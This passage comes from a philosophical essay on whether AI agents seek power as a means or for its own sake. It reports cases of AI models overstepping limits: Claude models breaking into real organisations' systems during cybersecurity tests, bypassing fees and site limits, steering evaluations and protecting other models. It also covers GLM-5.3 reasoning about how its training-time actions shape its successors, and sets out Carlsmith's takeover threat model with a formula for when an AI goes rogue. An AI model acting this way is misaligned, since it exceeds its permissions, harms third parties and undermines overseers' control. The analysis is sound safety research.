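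But they could also change what they reward. If they penalized agents for every server left idle, the same process should make the agents avoid holding servers they don't need.

### Desires that competition might favour

Selection works on many systems, some of which survive or get copied while others disappear. One version of the argument from selection concerned an AI that rewrites itself many times and loses its interest in sand but keeps its habit of gathering resources. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, gives a longer version, influenced by Land, who holds that what people suppose are only means are the only real purposes.

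The essay accepts that intelligence does not bring kindness and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, but it argues against expecting an AI that keeps improving itself to stay devoted to a trivial goal left over from its training. Where agents compete and improve themselves, the winners should tend to be those whose goals already involve becoming more intelligent, understanding more of the world and keeping their options open.

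The main reason is that a trivial goal takes continual work to pursue and preserve. A paperclip maximiser has to learn enough science and strategy to beat its rivals, and to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of the world changes. It has to keep caring about paperclips after discovering that this goal was an accident. It also has to refuse changes that would make its motives more adaptable, and defend itself against competitors that pursue power more directly.

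Even slightly slower growth could matter in a long competition. Suppose two AI systems start with equal resources. One grows by 10% a year, while the other has to use a few of its resources to make paperclips and grows by 9%. After a century the faster one has about 71% of their combined resources, and after five centuries about 99%.

An orthogonalist will answer that a paperclip maximiser need not fall behind, because it can do science now, grow by 10% like its rival, and make paperclips later. The essay accepts that an agent can use intelligence without valuing it for its own sake, but doubts that the agent's underlying motive would survive repeated changes in its understanding of the world.

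An AI devoted to intelligence would face the same difficulty, however, because it would have to decide whether a version of itself that thought faster but remembered less was more intelligent. The number of rival definitions of power suggests that it is no easier to define than a paperclip, so an AI devoted to power would also have to keep working out what its goal meant.

The essay draws some support from evolution. A claw helps an animal only in certain surroundings, but intelligence helps in nearly all, so selection might eventually turn intelligence from a means into an end. Human goals also seem to have broadened as people learned more, from exploring the next valley to mapping radiation from the early universe.

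But broader goals are not necessarily closer to power. The essay also mentions people who care about fictional characters or ruin their lives over chess, and neither interest gives them much more control over the world.

### What would count against the selection argument

The essay lists five observations that would count against its view:

- increasingly capable models perfectly preserve the goals they were trained on, even when their understanding of the world changes greatly
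- systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they started with, without drifting toward keeping more options open
- agents that pursue intelligence regularly lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals in complex environments
- reflection does not tend to unsettle narrow goals, in people or in AI systems
- one AI gains complete control and fixes a trivial goal in place before selection has had time to work

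Showing that a model's goals change would do little to support the essay's argument, because few people expect models to preserve their training goals perfectly, and a goal can change without moving toward power. For example, an AI might stop wanting paperclips and start wanting cakes. The contest between narrow agents and agents that value intelligence is a better test. Researchers could run it in a simulation if both kinds of agent started with the same abilities.

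The evidence on whether reflection changes people's goals is mixed. Physics students who learn that solid objects are nothing like what they had imagined still like the same music. But someone who loses their belief in God may change many of their goals.

One commenter on the essay gives the example of ants, which are very successful because they are well suited to their surroundings. Small AI agents could copy themselves using almost no resources and take useful mechanisms from their competitors. A huge number of these fast-changing agents might defeat a few brilliant ones.

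The reply is that ants are not competing with people for control of the universe, and that if the two did compete, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. This may be true, but the argument was about which agents survive and spread, and an agent can do both without trying to control the universe. Thinking also uses energy, so selection should favour agents that think less wherever the benefit of more thought would not make up for the extra energy used.

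Early lock-in is a more serious difficulty, which the essay calls "the real crux". An AI with a trivial goal may need to win only once. If the paperclip maximiser in the example of the two growing systems started with 100 times its rival's resources, the rival would need about 500 years to catch up. The paperclip maximiser could destroy it long before then.

The essay replies that maintaining complete control would still take intelligence, because the AI would have to repair itself, watch for new threats and prevent its successors from rebelling. But the AI could use that intelligence as a means of protecting its paperclips, just as a diver uses oxygen. With no competitors left, selection could act only among the AI's own parts and successors. They might start competing with one another, but this isn't guaranteed.

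### What orthogonality claims

Several critics of the essay complain that it attacks a claim that isn't part of the orthogonality thesis, even in its strong form. According to Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, the strong form adds that the existence of an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve the goal. In Arbital's example, an alien offers people a million dollars for every paperclip they make, and people would have no special trouble thinking about how to make a lot of them.

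Neither the orthogonality thesis nor its strong form implies anything about which goals training or competition is likely to produce. Some goals could be more common in AI systems even if all were equally easy to build in, just as grey cars outnumber pink ones though pink cars are no harder to build. Someone could therefore accept strong orthogonality and still expect most surviving AI systems to love power.

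The essay distinguishes what is possible from what is likely, and mainly addresses what is likely. Its critics reply that people who worry about AI already think it is hard to keep a goal stable through large changes in understanding, and that this is one reason they worry.

The part about efficiency is relevant to the strong form, because a trivial goal would pose an extra difficulty if it made an agent less efficient in a way that other goals did not. But a company selling paperclips to the alien would also have to keep track of what counted as a paperclip, and this seems unlikely to ruin the company.

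So the selection argument leaves the orthogonality thesis mostly intact. The argument could still be right about which AI systems will eventually exist, if competition lasts long enough and no early winner ends it.

### Written tests: InstrumentalEval and OLMo-3

InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark, consists of 76 written tasks of six types. The types test whether a model's answers express reasoning about evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, or deceiving people. A second model scores each answer between 0 and 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as instrumental behaviour.

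In one task, the model manages a five-day project, and a member of its team falls ill on the first day. According to the prompt, the boss will be angry and may replace the model. The model must then write the day's report. A model that conceals the illness is protecting its position, but the prompt gives it a goal, an obstacle and a reason to lie. A high score on tasks like this would be evidence of instrumental power-seeking. To detect intrinsic power-seeking, the benchmark would need tasks in which power was of no use.

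Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the benchmark to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. Its developers had released versions saved along the way. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. Alparslan and colleagues tested 16 versions on the same 76 tasks. Six of the results were:

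| Version of the model | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final release | 11.8% |

Between the imitation stage and the final release, 13 answers stopped counting as instrumental and 3 started to. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end.

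The peak at step 200 is less certain. The rate was 34.2% at step 175 and 38.2% at step 275, and with 76 tasks a single answer changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points. Most of the increase from 25% also happened before reinforcement learning began. A second judge agreed with the first about 69% of the time on average, but only 55% at step 200, not much better than chance with two possible verdicts.

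These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a model more inclined to seek power. They are a weaker test of the reinforcement argument, because it assumes that the training tasks themselves involve seeking power. Alparslan and colleagues observe that a reward for correct mathematics or code gives a model little direct incentive to acquire resources. An agent trained by running businesses or managing computers would be a better test.

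The fall may also be smaller than it looks. Alparslan and colleagues acknowledge that the later versions may only have become less likely to express such reasoning. The tasks also measure what a model writes about imagined situations, which may differ from what it does with real servers and real money.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests that required them to find a secret piece of information on a fictional target's computer. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

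Claude Mythos 5 placed a harmful package in a public software repository and eventually got into a real security company's database. Along the way, it tried to get money to pay for something it needed, failed, and went on with the exercise using a free alternative. This is how an agent behaves when it wants money as a means, since an agent that wanted money for its own sake would have had a reason to keep looking.

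Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise in any of the four incidents. The models did not try to hide what they had done or work with other agents, and in some cases they tried to stop. One, an internal research model, ended its attack when it realised its target was real, although it usually continued when researchers reran parts of the incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of tests, training and other activity, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as serious.

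So the access was a means of completing a task, and the problem was how far the models would go to complete it. Anthropic describes two faults, recklessness and biased reasoning. Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that it was not. When researchers made the evidence clearer, it acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the situation, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

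An AI that wanted power might make similar excuses, but Mythos 5 used its biased reasoning to justify finishing its exercise. This is perhaps what one should expect from reinforcement, since training rewards success every time but rewards power only when it contributes to success. Training therefore seems more likely to produce a desire to complete tasks, almost regardless of the consequences, than a desire for power.

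Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but such reasoning did not become more common as training went on, so the training tasks do not seem to have encouraged it directly.

Anthropic built these models and has arranged for an independent investigation of the incidents by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In July Anthropic accepted the models' statements that they thought they were in a simulation, but in September it said it should not have relied so heavily on those statements. Asking a model why it wants something is therefore a poor way to find out whether it wants power for its own sake.

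### Getting round restrictions

The incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published a month later, were much less severe. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access check, and got around the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic judged that the real-world effects were minimal. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

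A model that gets past a fee or a limit gains access that somebody meant to deny it, which is a modest kind of power. But the model may want that access for some further purpose, just as someone who sneaks past a ticket barrier usually wants to catch a train. Nothing in Anthropic's four categories is evidence that Claude collected access it had no use for.

These cases also offer little support for an aim at resistance. Claude met obstacles and overcame them, as Katsafanas would expect, but it did so by finding ways around them. An agent that wanted difficulty would not look for an easier route.

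### Influence without an assigned task

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic described cases in which models acted on their own motives against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model, shaping an evaluation or steering a human coworker. The influence in these cases did not serve the assigned task, but it may still have been a means to another goal. A model that protects another model seems to care about that model, and influence over an evaluation could serve almost any goal.

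ROME's cryptocurrency mining, which nobody had asked for, is ambiguous in the same way.

A report from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, describes a subtler kind of influence. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions will affect future models. For example, it may consider that if it misbehaves now, training could reinforce the misbehaviour and make it more likely later. It did this unprompted, in tests that did not mention training.

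A model that chooses its actions to shape its successors is trying to influence something important, even though this was not part of its task. Højmark and Newman think GLM-5.3 was protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. A model with worse goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and pursue those goals afterwards.

Bostrom lists keeping one's goals among the things that are useful for almost any purpose, and GLM-5.3's reasoning fits that description. Its reasoning seems to have been about how its successors would behave. A desire for influence for its own sake would have given it little reason to object to training that changed its other goals, as long as its successors had plenty of influence.

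Højmark and Newman guess that the reasoning developed during reinforcement learning, as the model became better at thinking about how to earn rewards. If so, training can produce habits of thought that extend well beyond the immediate task. Showing that training can also produce a desire for power would take further evidence.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

In almost all of these cases the power was useful for something, so an agent that wanted power for its own sake and one that wanted it as a means could have acted the same way. Better tests would make power useless or remove the task.

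Suppose an agent has a job that one server can finish in an hour, and it can rent up to ten. Researchers tell it that all the servers will be wiped when the job ends, and they deduct a small amount from its reward for each one it rents. An agent that wants servers only as a means should rent one. If it rents more, the researchers can increase the deduction until it stops, which would give them a rough measure of how much it wants the extra servers.

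The agent might rent a spare because it doubts what it has been told. To allow for this, the researchers could vary the chance that a second server will be needed, from 10% to 1% to zero, after showing the agent many times that these figures are accurate. The agent's motive to rent a spare as insurance should weaken as the chance falls, but an agent that desires power should still want one to some degree when the chance is zero.

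Testers should also offer the agent something equally useless that confers no power, such as Gallow's birthday candles. If it collects candles as readily as servers, it probably has a general tendency to collect things rather than a desire for power.

Another test would begin after an agent finished its job. The researchers would leave it running with nothing to do, access to money and computers, and a button to switch itself off. An agent with no further goals might press the button or do nothing. It might also check its work, like the AI that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips, so the researchers should choose a job whose result is beyond doubt. An agent with a desire for power would start gathering resources, while one with a drive toward resistance would look for another problem.

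This test is harder to apply to language-model agents, because their training may have taught them always to do something when it is their turn. The researchers would therefore have to look at what the agent chose to do and whether it kept returning to the same kind of activity.

To test whether an agent aims at resistance, researchers could offer it a choice between an easy task and a hard one with equal average reward. Success at the hard task would have to earn more, because the agent would fail at it more often. If the agent always succeeds at the easy task and succeeds at the hard one half the time, researchers could give 1 point for success at the easy task and 2 for success at the hard one, so that each is worth 1 point on average.

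An agent that chose the hard task might only like gambling. To check this, the researchers could add a coin toss that pays 2 points for heads and nothing for tails, which has the same odds and prize as the hard task but requires no effort. An agent that preferred the hard task to both the coin toss and the easy task would seem to want the difficulty, as long as the hard task took no longer and was not more interesting in some other way.

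If each motive acted alone, the results should look like this:

| Test | Wants power as a means | Has a taste for power | Aims at resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless servers at a small price | Declines them | Rents some | Declines them |
| Free time after the job | Stops | Gathers resources | Looks for a problem |
| Easy or hard task at equal reward | No preference, or the easy one | No preference, or the easy one | Chooses the hard one |

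A real agent could have several motives at once, so it might both choose hard tasks and rent useless servers. It might also choose hard tasks because its developers had rewarded it for attempting them, in which case it would have a learned taste for difficulty rather than a constitutive aim.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the training. They could train otherwise similar agents with and without rewards for gathering resources or attempting hard problems, then run the same tests on each. If only the rewarded agents rented useless servers, reinforcement would be the best explanation. To look for selection, they could let many versions of an agent compete, copy the ones still running at the end, and see whether later generations rented more useless servers. A constitutive aim should appear in every group, including agents penalised for choosing anything difficult.

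## What a constitutive aim at power would change in the case for catastrophe

If researchers ran these tests and found an aim at resistance in every agent, however they had trained it, Katsafanas would have good evidence for his theory. But it would not be obvious that people should worry more about AI. The existing argument for worrying relies on the usefulness of power. If agents also sought power simply because they were agents, that argument might become stronger, or it might hardly change.

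### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the best-known version of the argument. Its six premises, with the labels that Thorstad gives them, are that by 2070:

1. Possibility: people will be able to build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.
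2. Incentives: people will have strong incentives to build and use these systems.
3. Alignment Difficulty: it will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Power-Seeking: some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do, say, more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
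5. Disempowerment: this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: the loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it will drastically reduce how good the future can be.

Carlsmith gave the first four premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, each assuming that the earlier premises are true. These multiply to about 14%. He put the overall chance of catastrophe at about 5%, which implies a little over one in three for the last two premises together. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%. AI has advanced so much since then that the 65% for Possibility would have to be far higher today.

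A constitutive aim would mainly affect Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking. Carlsmith supports both by arguing that power is useful for most goals. He mentions that an AI might want power for its own sake but leaves this possibility aside. In a later essay on when AI systems would have reason to seek power, he calls it "an important structural departure" from the usual argument, because one would have to find out which desires training produces. If power were a constitutive aim, this would be unnecessary, and the argument would be as general as the one from usefulness.

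However, the aim would not automatically make an AI misaligned in Carlsmith's sense. He is concerned with systems that gain or keep power in ways their designers did not intend. An AI that seeks out difficult proofs but never takes anything it shouldn't does not pose this problem.

The other premises would be affected less. The incentives premise might weaken slightly if customers learned that AI agents liked to make work harder. The catastrophe premise concerns the value of a world run by AI. Some people are hopeful about such a world because they expect all very intelligent systems to end up wanting similar things, but Carlsmith doubts that they would converge on what is right. He says an AI programmed to lose at chess will not start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent. A constitutive aim at power would be a kind of convergence, but it would not correct a goal like losing at chess.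 Losing is quite hard when the opponent is also trying to lose, so the AI could satisfy its aim at resistance while keeping that goal.

### Reasons to worry more

The usual argument allows for some goals that power would not serve. Carlsmith imagines an AI that manages an electricity grid and wrongly plans to supply only one town, but gives a very low score to any plan to gain power that people did not intend it to have. He accepts that such an AI could exist. If agency required an aim at power, even this AI would have some reason to seek power, and its designers could not have prevented this by giving it a better goal.

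If an AI's aim at power came from drives, which outlast any particular goal, the aim would persist after the AI achieved its goals. An AI given only small, harmless jobs could still be driven to do more after finishing each one.

Carlsmith also thinks the usual danger arises only if an AI cares about outcomes in the world that are far enough in the future for it to have time to gain power and use it. An AI that cared only about answering each question politely would not meet this condition. If it also aimed at overcoming resistance, it would have a reason to prefer some situations to others. That aim would not necessarily make it patient, since an agent can meet and overcome resistance within a single short action. To make long plans for gaining power, it would need a lasting drive or some other distant goal.

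Reflection might make an AI more dangerous. Developers try to give AI systems values that restrain them, such as honesty and concern for people. An AI that followed Katsafanas's rule of giving up values that conflict with power might discard the ones that keep people safe. But it would not have to discard all of them. Honesty often makes a job harder, so an AI that wanted resistance to overcome might have less reason to give up honesty than an AI that only wanted results.

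### The cheque and the company

If Katsafanas is right, people also have a constitutive aim at power, yet few try to rule the world. Thorstad says this is partly because they expect to fail, but also because most of them find the prospect unappealing. So the aim alone does not seem to lead to attempts at domination.

One reply, which Carlsmith makes in defence of the argument from usefulness, is that people show restraint because they are weak. They have roughly the same abilities as those around them, and laws, moral scruples and lack of time also hold them back. For most people, trying to start a billion-dollar company isn't worth the effort, but they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. For an AI with much greater abilities, a great deal of power might be as easy to get as the cheque.

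This is a good reason not to take much comfort from how people behave, though it may not explain all of their restraint. Levinstein and Rushing note that many people would turn down the presidency. They also imagine a great mathematician who would cross the street for an extra $10 million but might not spend years getting rich when she could be proving theorems. More ability would make the money easier to get without necessarily making her want it more.

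Carlsmith's example is also awkward for the view that people constantly aim at resistance. Building a company involves a great deal of resistance and picking up a cheque involves almost none, so people who cared mainly about overcoming resistance would prefer to build the company. Most people would prefer the cheque, because they want what the money can buy. The reply from human weakness therefore gives more support to the view that power is useful than to the view that it is a constitutive aim.

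AI agents have sometimes behaved like the person who picks up the cheque. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world containing blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, but they learned to lock away ramps of no obvious use to them, because the seekers could have used the ramps to get over the hiders' walls. If the hiders had wanted a hard game, they might have left the seekers a ramp.

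Another reply to fears about AI is that people want power because evolution favoured those who sought it, and AI systems have a different history. Carlsmith answers that he infers nothing about AI from human nature, since power would be useful to a machine whatever its origins. Katsafanas cannot give the same answer so easily, because his case rests on drives that people might never have evolved.

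If every agent aims at power, that aim alone cannot explain why one agent becomes a tyrant and another a gardener, though it could contribute to both outcomes. To predict which agents will be dangerous, we would have to look at their abilities, their opportunities and what else they want.

### How much power, and over whom

A slightly misaligned AI might do no serious harm. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be bad enough to support the argument for catastrophe. An AI might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might want something else enough to outweigh that harm. An aim at overcoming resistance implies neither, because an agent could have that aim, care a great deal about people, and satisfy the aim by doing mathematics.

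An AI that wants a challenge could also satisfy that aim in silly ways. Huddleston, in *Normativity and the Will to Power*, compares the challenge of escaping detection as a serial killer with that of eating as many hot chicken wings as possible in a short time. Both offer plenty of resistance, so we can't tell from the fact that an AI wants a challenge whether it will choose a harmful one.

A defender of the argument for catastrophe could reply that developers might fail to give the AI values that rule out the murderous challenges. They might, but then the danger comes from failing to give it good values, which was already part of the usual argument.

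The constitutive claim would also limit the orthogonality thesis, which helps support the usual argument by allowing a very intelligent AI to have goals that are bad for people. The claim would rule out agents with no final interest in power, including some that people would most like to build. It gives little reason to expect fewer bad goals, because it adds an aim to every agent without removing any.

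Katsafanas's rule about conflicting values would not clearly favour people either. An AI that followed it might give up the hope of total control, because total control would leave nothing to resist it, but it might also give up the wish for a peaceful world.

*Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025) raises a different doubt about what kind of power an AI would seek. Arguments from instrumental convergence often assume that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would represent how the world works much as people do. Without this assumption, it is unclear whether the AGI would seek money, political influence or any other familiar kind of power. This weakens the usual argument, but some risk remains because the AGI might discover kinds of power that nobody had thought of or guarded. The article therefore recommends that researchers try to align both an AI's values and its model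 of the world with ours.

The same doubt applies to resistance. A crossword that takes a person an hour may offer an AI no resistance, while something people do without thinking may be very hard for it. If an AI wanted a challenge, people might not be able to guess where it would look for one.

### When going rogue would be worthwhile

In his later essay, Carlsmith says that he and others had too often moved from the claim that an AI has some reason to seek power to the claim that it will. He calls an AI "rogue" if it seeks power in problematic and unintended ways. To find out whether this would be rational for the AI, one has to compare its best rogue plan with the best thing it could do otherwise. Besides the chance of success, he considers four things:

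- satisfaction: how much the AI likes its best alternative to going rogue
- ambition: how much it values the power it would gain
- inhibition: how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power
- failure aversion: how much it dislikes trying and failing

If *p* is the chance of success, one simple way to combine them is to say that the AI will go rogue when

*p* × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − *p*) × failure aversion > satisfaction

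Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has an even chance of getting away with it, but would have to lie, steal and then live abroad under another name. Suppose, for illustration, that her ambition is 10, her inhibition 3, her failure aversion 8 and her satisfaction with her present job 2. The theft is worth 0.5 × (10 − 3) − 0.5 × 8, or −0.5, which is less than 2, so she keeps working.

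Now suppose that she loves a difficult break-in, and that pulling one off would be worth another 6 to her. The theft is then worth 0.5 × 13 − 0.5 × 8, or 2.5, so she steals the money. Carlsmith generally assumes that an agent would go rogue for the power it would have at the end, but he allows that it could also be drawn to what it has to do along the way. An aim at resistance would work like this, and could make an agent attempt something that the reward alone would not justify.

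An aim at resistance could also keep the agent at work. If the company gave the employee problems hard enough to raise her satisfaction from 2 to 5, she would stay. Similarly, an AI with this aim that had been given an absorbing job might prefer it to a takeover.

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for catastrophe relies heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. It could then ignore the risk of failure, and could probably find a method that its inhibitions did not rule out. Even a slight preference for more power might be enough to make it take over. In the example, if the theft were certain to succeed, it would be worth 7 to the employee even without her love of break-ins, and she would choose it over the more interesting job.

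An easy takeover offers little resistance, so an aim at resistance would add almost nothing to the AI's reasons in the case where the argument from usefulness is strongest. It might even count against a takeover, if the AI expected to have too few challenges afterwards. The aim would add most where a takeover was difficult but possible, and an AI that only wanted the results might decide not to risk it.

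Such cases could be important. Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to prevent any single AI from becoming powerful enough to take over easily. He is less hopeful about avoiding a situation in which humanity's safety depends partly on AI systems choosing not to seek power, or on people restricting what those systems can do. Several systems might then have a real but uncertain chance of success, alone or together. If they liked attempting things that were unlikely to succeed, the uncertainty would deter them less.

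Even so, a difficult takeover would be only one of many challenges an AI could take on. The aim would make a takeover more likely only if the AI preferred that challenge to all the others, including those its developers had provided.

### Which remedies would work

Carlsmith says developers can keep an AI from going rogue by shaping what it wants or by changing the options it has. He thinks most successful attempts will do both, just as people teach children that stealing is wrong and also lock their doors. The best combination depends on why the AI seeks power.

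If an AI wants power only as a means, developers can give it a goal that it can fully achieve. Once it has finished, it has little use for more power, unless power is so easy to get that it keeps collecting more to check its work. But an AI that had learned to love power might hold on to it after it had stopped being useful. Carlsmith describes a similar attachment in simulated agents that evolved in a world where trees hid them from predators. They became so attached to trees that, once past the age of reproduction, they starved rather than leave them. Finishing the job also wouldn't satisfy an AI that had drives of the kind Katsafanas describes.

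Time limits also work best against an AI that wants power as a means. An agent that must finish a coding task in the next ten minutes may not have time to break into other computers, even if they would help. Carlsmith sees two difficulties with relying on time limits. People will want AI systems to run companies and carry out other projects that last for years, and training may produce long-term goals that nobody intended. A very fast AI could also do a lot of harm in ten minutes. If the AI aimed at resistance, a time limit would not frustrate it and might make its work more enjoyable, as a clock does for some chess players.

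Training against power-seeking could help whether an AI seeks power as a means to something else, from a learned taste, or as a constitutive aim. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that strongly discouraging the power-seeking that developers can observe would help a great deal. Training might even teach an AI not to consider plans for gaining power, just as most people rarely consider murder. But if the AI wanted something that power would help it get, such plans would still serve its goals, and developers would be relying on it never to notice. With a learned taste, training might remove the desire itself, although it might also teach the AI to hide it. No training could remove a constitutive aim without ending the AI's agency, but developers could still change how strong the aim was and what the AI did about it, just as a person who will always want challenges can learn not to seek them by breaking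 into other people's bank accounts.

The remedy that follows most clearly from the constitutive claim is to give AI harmless challenges. An AI that aims at resistance can find it in a hard game or an unsolved problem. These would not satisfy an AI that wants computers in order to cure a disease, because it would still need the computers. An AI that likes power might enjoy ruling an imaginary kingdom, but it would probably prefer a real one. Even for an AI that aims at resistance, the challenges would have to suit whatever it was doing and stay hard as it improved, without using ever more of the world's computers.

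| Remedy | Power as a means | Learned taste for power | Constitutive aim at resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals the AI can fully achieve | Help, unless power is almost free | Little help | Little help if the AI has drives |
| Short time limits | Help if the AI cannot gain power quickly | Help only if the taste is short-term too | May help, since resistance can be brief |
| Training against power-seeking | May help, but power stays useful | May remove the taste or hide it | May weaken or redirect the aim |
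| Harmless challenges | No help | Little help | Help if they stay hard enough |

Carlsmith suggests making rogue plans less likely to succeed, which should discourage any AI that wants the power at the end but could attract one that wants resistance, as a better lock may attract someone who enjoys picking locks. On the rough score used earlier for chess opponents, which multiplies the chance of success by the chance of failure, a break-in that works 95% of the time scores about 0.05. Security that cuts the chance of success to 50% raises the score to 0.25, and the score falls to about 0.02 only when that chance is down to 2%. Moderate security would therefore make the break-in more tempting to such an AI, although it would also stop half of the attempts.

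Developers who do not know why an AI seeks power could combine several remedies. Strong security and training against power-seeking would be sensible whatever the reason, and giving the AI interesting work would do little harm if it did not care about the work. But relying on interesting work alone would be a mistake, because an AI with a constitutive aim at resistance would still have all the usual reasons to want money and computers.

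### How much the total would change

A calculation with made-up figures shows how much the constitutive claim might matter to somebody who doubts it. Suppose that the chance of dangerous power-seeking is 40% if the claim is false, and that this person gives the claim a 10% chance of being true of AI. If its truth would raise the chance of danger to 60%, the total is

0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 42%

If its truth would instead lower the chance of danger to 20%, perhaps because AI systems would be content with harmless challenges, the total is

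0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 20% = 38%

So the person's estimate moves up or down by two percentage points. It would be only 46% even if the claim's truth made danger certain, and still 36% if the claim's truth ruled danger out.

Both 60% and 20% may be too far from 40%. The aim would change the chance of danger that much only if it were strong enough to affect what AI systems do, and a constitutive aim could be very weak. The 20% figure also assumes that the aim would often outweigh the AI's instrumental reasons for seeking power, which would remain. If the truth of the claim changed the chance of danger by only 2 percentage points, the total risk would change by 0.2 points. By comparison, Carlsmith's overall estimate of the risk more than doubled in about a year for other reasons.

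The claim would matter more to someone who found Katsafanas's argument convincing and thought it applied to machines. If this person gave the claim a 50% chance of being true of AI, the totals would be 50% and 30%, and it would be well worth finding out whether the aim made AI systems more or less dangerous.
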